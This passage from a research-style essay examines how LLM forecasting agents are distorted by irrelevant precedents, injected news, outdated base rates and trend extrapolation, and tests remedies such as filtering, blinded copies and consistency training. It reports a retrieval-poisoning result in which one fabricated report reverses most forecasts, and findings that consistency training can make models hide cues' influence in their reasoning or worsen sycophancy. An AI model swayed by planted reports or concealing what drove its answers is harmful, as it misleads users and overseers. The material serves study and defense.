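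Leaked outcomes would also spoil a test of unrelated precedents. A model that has read how an event ended will give a probability close to 0% or 100%, and a story about the Moon landing can then move that probability by only a few percentage points. The story would look harmless even if it considerably changed forecasts of events that are still open.

The safest solution is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open betting questions, without access to market prices. On the 64 questions that closed within the next few days, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without (lower is better). The score without search is much worse than always answering 50%. The latest news probably matters most for questions this close to their deadline, so search is likely to help less with events further in the future.

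### Balanced articles and false ones

Adding news can also make a forecast worse, even when the added articles don't favour either answer. Lu and Zhang tested this on 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes, using three systems based on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To avoid leaking the outcomes, they dated each real article by the day a web crawler saved it, not by the date printed on the page.

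They then had a language model write five articles to add to each question. In one version, the articles were meant to give equal weight to both sides. In another, the articles were false and supported the opposite of the system's original forecast. The table gives the Brier scores.

| System | No news | Real news | Plus five balanced articles | Plus five opposing articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
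| Qwen, basic | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
| Qwen, cautious | not reported | 0.184 | 0.227 | 0.372 |
| Hermes | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.252 | not reported |

The cautious version of Qwen kept fewer articles, and its prompt stressed base rates. Even so, the balanced articles worsened its score by 0.043, about four times the improvement GPT-5.1 got from averaging ten runs. In all three systems, these articles raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points, although only 15% of the events happened.

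Even a "balanced" article can contain relevant evidence, though. One question asked whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. The supposedly neutral article reported that two regulators had demanded records and that the company's reserves were nearly $1 billion short. A reader who believed this should think insolvency more likely. Some of the shift may therefore have been a reasonable response to invented facts, and the experiment can't show how much came from adding text alone.

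The real news had already worsened the forecasts more than the balanced articles did. It raised the basic Qwen system's average forecast from 33% to 49% and worsened its score from 0.159 to 0.250, the score for always answering 50%. But the system also became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The articles seem both to have contained useful information and to have raised forecasts in general, much as the gloomy theory of history did in Bojic's experiment. This may be because journalists write more often about things that might happen than about things that won't. Alur and colleagues' system, which used a much stronger model and a better search, did not have this problem.

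False articles did not always make the forecasts less accurate. When Lu and Zhang added five false articles that all supported No, the basic Qwen system's score improved from 0.250 to 0.217, because its forecasts had been far too high and the articles lowered them.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They put one invented report first among five news passages. Among forecasts that had pointed the other way, the report reversed 74% on betting-market questions and 82% on share-price questions. Running the system again without the report reversed 17% on the share-price questions.

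Each report described an event that would have been relevant to the forecast if it were true, and the models had no way to check. A forecaster who reads a plausible report that Apollo's largest customer has left should raise the probability of a withdrawal, even if the report later turns out to be false. When asked whether single passages were fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the invented ones but also 46% of the real ones, so filtering out suspicious articles would also remove many genuine reports.

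Zhang and Stadie's control condition is more informative about added text in general. They replaced the invented report with a real article from the same two weeks that the system had not retrieved. This changed 17% of decisions on the betting-market questions, meaning that the forecast moved to the other side of 50%. About 7% changed even when the system ran without an added article. For share prices, the real article changed 22% of decisions, but running a similar system twice changed 18%, so most of that may have been chance. Some of the remaining changes were probably justified, because the article could contain real news about the question.

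Their study doesn't report Brier scores, but its share-price forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time without the invented report and 52% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average changed little because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the report happened to point in the right direction, and fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed in the wrong direction.

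Reading more articles weakened the influence of a single invented report, at least for some models. In Zhang and Stadie's reconstruction of the AIA Forecaster, each copy of the model read about 22 passages, including the invented report. With three of the models, the report reversed 54% of opposing forecasts, compared with 80% for systems that read only five passages. With Grok 4.20, the extra reading barely changed the rate, which was 96% compared with 97%.

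None of these experiments added an unrelated article, such as one about Apollo 13, so nobody has measured how that affects a retrieval-augmented forecast. An experimenter could test this with a small change to Lu and Zhang's set-up. They could replace the balanced articles with one report on Apollo 13, and compare the result with a repeat run and with a run that adds an equally long report on a relevant withdrawal. They would have to add the Apollo 13 report after the relevance rating, or the system would probably discard it and the experiment would test the rating step instead of the forecast.

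## Real historical patterns applied after conditions have changed

Even a relevant precedent can mislead a forecaster if the conditions behind it no longer hold. If 17 of 20 software companies went ahead with their listings while share prices were rising, and prices then fall by a third, those 17 cases become much weaker evidence that Apollo will go ahead with its own listing.

### Four amendments and a deadline

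FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* (Dan Schwarz, May 2026) describes a forecast of whether the Council of the European Union would amend its Iran nuclear sanctions between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The Council had already done so in February, April, July and September. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, with tools for searching and reading web pages, put the chance of another amendment at 95% in two separate runs. The Council adopted no qualifying amendment in that period. Its next amendment came in March 2026.

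According to Schwarz, the earlier amendments had been building up to an external deadline in mid-October. The September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to meet that deadline. Once it was in place, the Council had no pressing reason to act again before the end of the year.

The agent had found all of this. It named the package and the deadline and noted that the package was comprehensive, "potentially reducing the immediate need for further action". It then dismissed the point because a pause of several months would contradict the established pattern. That reasoning is circular, since the question was whether the pattern would continue.

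The pattern didn't justify 95% even if there was no reason to think it had ended. The four amendments had only three gaps between them, each two to three months long, and for the answer to be Yes, the next gap also had to be no longer than about three months. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the count, so three out of three becomes four out of five, or 80%. It would take 18 such gaps in a row to reach 95%. The agent was too sure of a short pattern, and it also ignored a good reason to think the pattern had ended.

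### The peso and the New York election

Schwarz gives two more examples from the same agent. One question was whether Argentina's peso would fall at least 8% in official value between October 15 and December 31, 2025. It had already lost 6.5% in five days, and the agent put the chance at 85%. An election was six days away and the governing party was ahead, which would normally be good for the currency. The agent mentioned the election but gave it little weight. The governing party did well, the peso rose roughly 10% the next day, and by the end of the year its loss was about 5%.

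The other question was whether at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. Turnout had not reached that level since 2001, and the agent gave a 25% chance, but 2.2 million people voted. The earlier elections had been uncompetitive, while this one had an independent candidate trying to mobilise people shut out of the party primaries. Turnout in the primary had also matched that of recent general elections.

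The agent based its New York forecast on a long record from a less eventful period, but it based its peso forecast on five days of panic. A longer record, such as how often the peso loses 8% in eleven weeks, would probably have helped with the peso. Advice to trust history less would have improved the New York forecast but perhaps not the peso forecast.

The agent also seems to have made some allowance for the unusual race in its New York forecast, though not enough. None of the five mayoral elections between 2005 and 2021 reached 1.3 million votes, so the rule of succession gives a one in seven (14%) chance that the next one would. The agent's forecast was well above that, at 25%.

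### What a list of failures can show

Schwarz picked these cases from failed forecasts and gives no error rate. Schwarz reports seeing this error more often than the opposite one, but gives no counts for either. FutureSearch sells forecasts, and the article links to its service.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would produce failures like the sanctions forecast. If an agent correctly assigns a 95% probability to each of 200 events, about ten won't happen. Someone who reads only those ten will often find a clue that the agent seems to have underweighted.

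The cases come from *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), in which agents answered 1,417 questions about late 2025. The agents used a stored collection of about 15 million documents so that they couldn't look up the outcomes. Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts. Some had the worst scores overall, and others had done worst compared with a stronger system the researchers had built.

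The experts judged most of the 130 forecasts high quality and found significant reasoning errors in 24. They kept an error only if the agent repeated it in a second run. One of the five kinds of error they list is following a base rate too strictly after something had disrupted it, but they don't say how many of the 24 it accounts for. They didn't review successful forecasts, where an agent may have followed an outdated pattern and been lucky. Opus 4.6 was still the most accurate of the four agents they compared, with a Brier score of 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.143.

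A controlled test could show whether agents make this mistake regularly. An experimenter could describe the same four amendments in two prompts, adding in one that the September package had met the deadline and in the other that the deadline had moved to the following June. A good forecaster should give a clearly lower probability when the deadline has been met. Repeating the test with many patterns would measure how strongly a model responds to changed conditions, using cases that weren't chosen because the model had failed on them.

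### Growth that comes to an end

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. Part of it comes from ForecastBench-Sim, a set of questions about Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities and fight wars. A model reads a report on the first 60 turns, then forecasts things like a civilisation's treasury 30 to 210 turns later. The outcomes are available without a long wait because the game can be played on immediately.

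For each forecast, the models had to give a value that the true number had a 10% chance of falling below, then do the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Merrill and colleagues scored these answers with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results. Lower scores are better.

One part of the score depends on the gap between the forecast's 90% value and the outcome. The penalty is a tenth of the gap if the outcome is below the 90% value and nine tenths if it is above. Suppose one model's 90% value is 1,000 measles cases and another's is 5,000. If there are 200 cases, the penalties are 80 for the first model and 480 for the second. If there are 4,000 cases, they are 2,700 and 100. The higher value therefore scores better in a severe epidemic but worse in an ordinary one.

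The researchers then ranked the models by general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the forecast scores. A value of +1 in the table would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 would mean that they always forecast worse.

| What the models forecast | How far ahead | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | 30 turns | +0.67 |
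| Freeciv | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Steady growth, then a sudden fall | 210 steps | +0.61 |
| Measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 cases | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

When a series had accelerating growth that could then reverse, more capable models forecast it better over short periods but worse over long ones. They still forecast steadily growing series better, even though those series also fell suddenly, so the problem seems to be the combination of accelerating growth and a reversal. The more capable models recognised the accelerating growth more accurately and raised the upper values of their forecasts to follow it, while the lower values stayed much the same.

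Reversals were common in the game, with treasuries falling more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports that, at the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended up below a level they should have fallen below only 10% of the time. The game is much simpler than the real world, though, and its civilisations follow fixed rules.

The simulated epidemics were a harsh test. The prompt gave the models only the rising phase, as a list of unlabelled numbers, with no indication of when the turn would come. Every epidemic then reversed, so a model that continued the curve was bound to be wrong. The measles data are fairer, because Merrill and colleagues used every suitable season instead of picking dramatic ones. But measles outbreaks always end, and any forecaster who knew what the numbers meant would have realised this. When the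 prompt identified the numbers as data on a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks shrank from −0.50 to −0.08.

Identifying the subject didn't always help the models. Telling them that the data showed hyperinflation made no difference to the correlation, although they could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 direct tests. Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s might stabilise after a currency reform, but its forecast followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. This resembles the sanctions forecast, where the model also gave a reason for a change and then didn't account for it.

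These results apply to forecasts of quantities that include extreme values. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, such as whether a treasury would be larger than before, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. Such questions don't measure how far a model's highest values lie above the outcome. The study therefore gives a reason to be careful when asking how large an epidemic or a price rise might become, but no reason to choose a weaker model for the Apollo question.

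### Last week's winners

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that GPT-4o also extrapolates over much shorter periods. They recreated about 1,300 weekly contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks using only their returns over the previous 12 weeks, without company names.

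Chen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each past week's return affected the model's rankings. The coefficient was 38.84 for the latest week and 2.94 for the week before. An extra 10 percentage points of return last week moved a stock up by almost four places, while the same increase a week earlier moved it up by only 0.3 places. For the human contestants, the coefficients were 12.62 and 2.31. When the researchers replaced returns with rankings, GPT-4o's forecast was almost a copy of last week's result.

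Actual returns did not follow this pattern. The latest week's return had no detectable relation to the next week's, and higher returns in the three weeks before the latest one were followed by slightly lower returns. Both people and GPT-4o therefore gave a lot of weight to recent returns that had little predictive value.

Asking for a ranking exaggerates this mistake, because a forecaster has to put one of the ten stocks first even with no useful information for choosing between them. But GPT-4o also output a confidence level for each ranking, and the average of 73% is hard to justify.

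A second experiment is more informative about changed conditions. Chen and colleagues generated artificial monthly market returns that tended to continue, tended to reverse, or were unrelated from month to month. When returns strongly reverse, a good month usually comes before a bad one, so a forecaster should treat a recent gain quite differently than when returns continue. GPT-4o treated it almost the same way, with a coefficient for the latest month of 6.6 when returns strongly continued, 6.4 when they were unrelated and 5.9 when they strongly reversed. Twelve months are too few to detect a weak tendency, but a strong reversal should be visible as returns swing up and down.

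Asking GPT-4o to avoid human biases had little effect on its forecasts for the real market. Adding a summary of research on this particular bias reduced the coefficient from 9.17 to 5.55. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 gave similar forecasts, but all three models are now old.

Newer agents have made similar mistakes with economic data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) reports three sharp monthly reversals in official statistics. All four agents tested erred in the same direction each time, and all four got the sign of the change in industrial production wrong. Three reversals are too few to estimate an error rate, but averaging the four forecasts would not have removed their shared error.

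In all these cases, the models followed a recent trend, much as they can give too much weight to recent news. A longer record that included similar episodes could have corrected some of the errors, because most house price booms, hyperinflations and epidemics end.

### Asking for the base rate

The simplest way to bring in a longer record is to ask the model for one. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a plain forecasting prompt on 100 ForecastBench questions. In one addition, they asked the model for the historical frequency of similar events and told it to adjust that frequency to the case. In another, they asked it to think in frequencies, such as in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen.

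The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not search the web. In a simple comparison, asking the models for the historical frequency improved the Brier score by 0.016 over the plain prompt, and asking them to think in frequencies improved it by 0.019. Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts. But this comparison treats the four models' answers to a question as independent, even though a surprising outcome affects all four. In the main analysis, which accounts for differences between questions and between models, the improvements were 0.011 and 0.014, and neither was significant.

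The gain may also have come partly from lower forecasts overall. The average forecast was 45.3% with the plain prompt, 42.8% with the historical-frequency prompt and 42.7% with the other. If most of the events didn't happen, lowering every forecast a little would improve the score even if the models recalled no useful history.

A prompt that told the models to start from a prior probability and apply Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030 in the main analysis and pushed forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt did. Starting from a base rate and adjusting it is the same idea, but the models had to invent both the starting point and the strength of the evidence. That is much harder than doing the arithmetic with stated figures, which newer models do almost perfectly.

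In a follow-up with six models, including o1, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, but no combination reliably improved accuracy. Asking for a base rate therefore seems harmless and perhaps slightly useful, at least for these older models without search.

Guidance can help newer models more. Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same research summaries with either a short prompt or a longer one containing forecasting tips. The longer prompt improved its score from 0.141 to 0.129 but made no difference to the Opus 4.6 agent, which scored 0.131 either way. The comparison can't identify which tips helped Gemini.

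### Calculating a starting point

A system can also calculate a starting probability instead of asking the model to recall one. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built an agent that does this. For a question about whether a share will be above a certain price on Friday, it looks up the current price and how much the share usually moves, then calculates a probability. Next, it looks for relevant facts that the calculation leaves out, such as a new ceasefire. It gives each fact a likelihood ratio and multiplies the odds by it. (The starting probability often comes from a formula, so it isn't always a base rate in the strict sense, but it has the same role.)

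On betting-market questions settled in April and May 2026, this agent did better than an ordinary search agent using the same model. With GPT-5.4, the score improved from 0.134 to 0.123 on Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi. Both scores were also better than those of the market prices at the time of the forecasts. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.098 and the adjustments improved this only to 0.094, so most of the accuracy came from the calculation based on past data.

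Cao and colleagues also checked the adjustments for a sample of questions on share prices. Another language model, with information about what had happened in the meantime, rated 73% of the adjustments as having the right direction and 66% as having a suitable size. The agent gave new facts too much weight much more often than too little. It also missed some facts. For forecasts settled on April 22, it included news of a ceasefire with Iran only about half the time, although that news was a main cause of a broad rise in share prices.

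This result is nearly the opposite of what Schwarz reports. The models or the questions may explain the difference, since share prices already reflect most public news and a sanctions schedule doesn't. A judge who knows what happened can also be too quick to call an adjustment excessive. But the result is a good reason not to tell every model to distrust historical patterns, because doing so could make an existing error worse on questions about share prices.

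### When to leave a reference class

The sanctions question was whether there would be at least one amendment in an eleven-week period, so the reference class should consist of periods of about that length. A forecaster could count such periods in 2025, when amendments were frequent, or over the past ten years, which may include much quieter times. The closest match would be periods just after a major package met a deadline, but there may be only a handful of those. If these classes give very different base rates, the forecast should be less certain than any one of them alone would justify.

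The next step is to ask what caused the past cases and whether that cause still operates. When the Council passed all four amendments in 2025, the deadline was still ahead. By mid-October it would be past, and the September package had already dealt with it. This change matters because it affects the reason for the amendments and was absent from all the earlier cases. A new press officer at the Council would also be a change, but it would not be a reason to expect fewer amendments. Some conditions always change, so a forecaster who abandons the reference class at every change will never use a base rate.

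Leaving a reference class doesn't have to be all or nothing. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the deadline was the main cause of the amendments. If it was, the chance of another one before the end of the year is perhaps 15%. If it wasn't, the pattern still holds and the chance is 80%. These figures are only illustrative, but they combine easily:

0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 80% = 34.5%

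If the forecaster is 50% sure that the deadline was the cause, the result is 47.5%. The forecast returns to 80% only if the forecaster is certain that the deadline was not the cause. Even a modest doubt about the cause should therefore have lowered the agent's forecast a lot. Given the actual outcome, a forecast of 34.5% would have had a squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.90 for the agent's 95%.

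A new cause can also make an event more likely than its history suggests. Liptay and colleagues describe a Brazilian recycling bill that had been repeatedly scheduled for a vote in 2025 but not voted on. The Opus 4.6 agent gave it a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year. But Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed quickly. The house approved it 12 days before the summit opened. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate. In a second run, the agent found the connection but still gave only 35%.

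Sometimes the best way to correct for a misleading historical pattern is to use a more suitable one. Another question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a national strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of December 2025. The agent gave 72%, partly because the lecturers' short warning strikes had usually led to indefinite ones. The stronger system gave 30%, and its explanation mentioned that the union usually waits several weeks after suspending a warning strike and that universities close for Christmas. No such strike took place, and the two sides signed an agreement on December 23. Both forecasts relied on the past, but the agent's pattern was about whether a long strike would follow at all, not whether it would begin within the question's eleven weeks.

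## Ways to keep forecasts steady without discarding base rates

A model that ignored every past case would avoid being misled by an unrelated precedent such as Apollo 13, but it would also ignore a useful base rate, such as 17 of 20 similar companies going ahead with their listings. A good remedy reduces the effect of unrelated precedents without changing the effect of related ones, so testing a remedy requires measuring both effects.

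### A test with three prompts

The simplest way to measure both is to ask a model the same question in three separate conversations. The first prompt contains only the question about Apollo's share listing. The second adds a paragraph about Apollo 13, and the third instead adds a paragraph of equal length about the competing payroll company that withdrew its own filing last month.

Suppose the model forecasts 12% with no precedent, 19% with a paragraph about Apollo 13 and 30% with one about the competitor. In log-odds these are −1.99, −1.45 and −0.85, so the Apollo 13 paragraph shifted the forecast by 0.54 and the competitor paragraph by 1.15. The model is selective, because the relevant case moved the forecast about twice as far, but Apollo 13 is irrelevant and should not have moved it at all.

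The competitor's effect also looks too large. With a likelihood ratio of 2, as in the earlier example, the forecast should rise from 12% to about 21%, a log-odds shift of 0.69. The gap between the model's two shifts is close to that, at about 0.60. Perhaps any story about a cancelled plan adds 0.54 to this model's log-odds, and the model then adds roughly the right amount for the competitor. If so, fixing the first problem would also fix most of the second.

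Other results would call for different remedies:

| No precedent | Apollo 13 | Competitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 21% | The model responds only to evidence, and by the right amount |
| 12% | 19% | 30% | It responds more to evidence, but also to irrelevant text |
| 12% | 19% | 19% | It responds to any story of failure in the same way |
| 12% | 12% | 12% | It ignores both precedents |

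A researcher who tried only Apollo 13 would give the model in the last row full marks.

The two paragraphs should be the same length because longer prompts can change answers by themselves. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) had models answer factual questions from very long collections of passages. When they filtered out misleading passages, most of the improvement came from shortening the prompt, not from removing misleading content. The paragraphs should also go in the same place in the prompt. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports that even a well-calibrated model showed a pronounced bias depending on where one strong piece of evidence appeared in a list of ten.

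Each forecast should be an average of at least 20 runs, so that chance doesn't hide a small effect. Repeating the Apollo 13 paragraph within a prompt is a less reliable way to reveal such an effect. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo et al., 2026) found that the effect of a repeated assertion levels off at a point that depends on the question and the model. Some answers flipped almost at once, and others never changed.

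Adding a prompt about Apollo 11, which landed successfully, separates the effect of the ending from the effect of mentioning the Moon. Suppose the forecast with this prompt is 14%, a shift of 0.18. The average of the two shifts, 0.36, is the effect the stories share. Half the difference between them, also 0.18, is the effect of how the story ended.

These comparisons show that a forecast moved, but measuring how much the movement reduces accuracy requires resolved questions and far more data. If the true probability is 12%, a forecast of 19% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0049, while the outcome of each question changes the score by much more. It would take roughly 350 similar questions to distinguish this loss clearly from chance.

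The questions also have to be new to the model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared 15 models on questions from the forecasting site Manifold. The large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than the small ones, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on questions that closed after all the models' training data ended.

### The same figures in 2005 and 2030

Economists have used a similar test, changing something that shouldn't matter to see whether the forecast moves. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the American interest rate, growth and inflation for a particular day and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They gave the real date in one prompt, such as May 15, 2005, and in another kept the same figures but dated them February 15, 2030. In both prompts, they told the model not to use any knowledge of the world after May 15, 2002, apart from those figures.

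A model that followed this instruction would use only the figures and general economics, so its forecasts should be the same whether the prompt gives the real date or 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev ran each prompt 100 times, for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models, versions of Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave forecasts that changed with the stated date, most of all around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008 and the real date, the models mostly recognised the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts than they did when the stated date was 2030.

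The researchers compared the two full sets of 100 forecasts instead of only their averages. This method suits precedents well because it would reveal a precedent that raises half of the forecasts and lowers the other half, an effect that an average would hide. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two sets in the share of forecasts at or below any one value. If 80% of the runs without a precedent give 15% or less, but only 45% of the runs with Apollo 13 do, the statistic is at least 0.35. To test whether chance could explain a gap, they shuffled the forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times and counted how often a gap at least that large appeared. They also corrected for making 80 comparisons, since a few would look significant by chance.

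Eliseev and Seleznev then tested their assumption that the date shouldn't matter by moving the fake date through the years up to 2035. The forecasts mostly changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, so some of its failures may have had a harmless cause. The equivalent check for Apollo 13 is to swap it for several other unrelated stories.

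Models that fail the test may have used knowledge they were told not to use, or they may have misunderstood which date was the limit. Reading their explanations doesn't show which happened. DeepSeek's reasons for its 2008 forecasts often looked sensible and mentioned nothing forbidden. They seemed suspicious only because the model, given the same figures, put more emphasis on inflation risk when the date was 2030.

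### Removing the text before the forecast

The most obvious remedy for irrelevant text is to delete it. In System 2 Attention, which Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) describe in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, the model first rewrites the prompt without the parts that could distort the answer, then answers using only the rewritten version. According to a summary in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this worked better than ordinary prompting on factual questions, mathematical word problems and longer written answers when the prompts contained opinions or irrelevant information.

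The method depends on the model identifying Apollo 13 as irrelevant. That is probably easier than producing a good forecast, because the model can assess the precedent separately. But the model can also drop something useful when rewriting, such as the sentence about the 20 similar companies, and a user who sees only the final forecast won't know. It would be safer to have the model list its proposed deletions so that a person can check them.

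Newer methods try to measure relevance. *Entropic Context Shaping* (2026) points out that filters based on similarity of meaning remove repetition but let through "red herrings", facts that are true and new but useless, such as a conductor's enjoyment of jazz in a word problem. The paper proposes filtering each piece of text by how it changes the model's probabilities for the possible answers.

*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) describes a related approach, hiding parts of a long text to see whether the answer changes. On a task that required combining several facts, a filter trained on these results scored at least 99% in every run. A filter trained on the model's attention scored from 36% to 98%, partly because models attend to outdated facts that they don't use in the answer.

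Allchin's tasks had known answers and known evidence, so the text that changed the answer was also the text that should have changed it. But a forecast can change in response to irrelevant text. Mentioning Apollo 13 raised the forecast from 12% to 19%, so a filter that keeps whatever changes the answer would keep that mention. Finding out which text a model uses is a good way to diagnose the problem, but someone still has to decide which text it should use.

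Removing half of the misleading passages from a prompt helps much less than removing all of them, and may achieve little. Gao and colleagues varied the share of misleading passages, which were on the topic of the question but didn't contain the answer. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total loss of accuracy came from the first tenth of these passages. Their explanation is that the shares of attention a model gives to all the text add up to 1, and a misleading passage gets almost as much as the right one. In their illustration with 100 distracting documents, making ten of them misleading cuts the attention on the right passage by 76%.

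The questions were factual and came with up to 128,000 tokens of text, so one paragraph about a Moon mission may do less harm. But the researchers found their misleading passages by keyword search, which would also match an article about Apollo 13 to a question about a company called Apollo.

The three-prompt test can show whether a filter removes too much. If the forecasts change from 12%, 19% and 30% to 12%, 12% and 21%, the filter has worked. If all three become 12%, it has also removed the information about the competitor.

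### Asking a copy that never saw the text

A filter helps only if the model then answers in a conversation that doesn't contain the original text. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) demonstrated this with 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Two models made each decision with and without information about the person's race and gender. The table shows how far this information moved the log-odds of "yes" in either direction, on average, under different instructions.

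| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only the redacted version, shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction took the answers further from the ones the models gave when they really didn't have the information. This agrees with the failed attempts to make GPT-4o ignore a prediction about the weather. Yet some of the instructions did reduce the average difference between groups, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have thought they helped. (The shifts look enormous partly because the models were often very sure. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% is a shift of 2.3, but it rarely changes a decision.)

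Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called its copy in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in only 24%, and 78% of Qwen's calls still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers instead supplied the answer of a properly blinded copy, both models mostly adopted it, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

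The models didn't always adopt the blinded copy's answer, though. In another experiment, they had to take sides in disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user, and 76% when it didn't. Someone who wants a forecast that isn't influenced by the Apollo 13 story should therefore use the copy's number directly, instead of giving it to a model that has already read the story.

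Blinding removes good evidence along with bad. This isn't a problem for the decisions Christian and Mazor study, because they define the fair answer as the one the model gives without knowing race or gender. But a forecaster who doesn't know about the competitor's withdrawal will give a worse forecast. A blinded copy is therefore best used for the baseline forecast, which the forecaster can then adjust for related precedents.

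### Training for the same answer

Developers can also try to make the model less sensitive to irrelevant text. In consistency training, the model first answers a plain prompt, and developers then train it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains irrelevant text. For the share listing, the model would learn to answer 12% whether or not the prompt mentions Apollo 13. The training target is the model's first answer, so developers don't need to know the right answer.

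Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested consistency training on multiple-choice questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. One version of the training used the model's written answers, and another used its internal activity as it read the prompt. Gemma 3 27B resisted the suggestion 68% of the time before training and about 80% after either version. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, rose from 86% to 89% with the written answers and to 87% with the internal activity. Accuracy on questions without a suggested answer rose slightly for Gemma and fell by 1 to 3 points for Gemini.

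Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this with four training methods on two small models. They took questions that the models got wrong and added a hint naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the correct hints lost about as much influence as the wrong ones.

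This isn't surprising, because a hint such as "I believe the answer is B" includes no reasoning, so a model that can't answer the question can't tell whether the hint is correct. But the text of a precedent shows whether it is about a competitor or a spacecraft. A training set for forecasts could set a target of 12% for prompts that mention Apollo 13 and 21% for prompts that mention the competitor. It's uncertain whether this would teach a model to respond only to relevant precedents. When Gupta and colleagues made one method's targets depend on whether the hint was correct, they mostly weakened the training.

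The position of the hint also mattered. All the training hints came before the question, and when a wrong hint came at the very end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. A model that learned to disregard Apollo 13 at the start of a prompt might therefore still respond to it when a user mentions it last. The training also left the underlying mechanism in place. When the researchers reset a few attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) to their state without the hint, they corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors that hints had caused.

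Some forms of this training can also hide the influence of a precedent. The target answers come from prompts without a hint, so they never mention one. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on such answers mentioned hints less often, even when the hint had changed their answer. A user who read the reasoning would then be less likely to notice the precedent's influence.

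Their alternative controls only how often the model gives the suggested answer. If a model chooses it in 40% of runs with the hint and 5% without, the training rewards runs that bring the 40% closer to 5%, regardless of the reasoning. On kinds of hints absent from training, this method reduced the hints' effect at least as much as training on written answers did, and the models mostly kept mentioning the hints. Imran and colleagues note that the method could also match whole distributions of answers, which percentage forecasts would need.

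Consistency training assumes that the answer to the plain prompt is good. If the model's baseline forecasts hedge towards 50%, the training will teach it to hedge under more conditions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. The training reduced some of these habits but made sycophancy worse.

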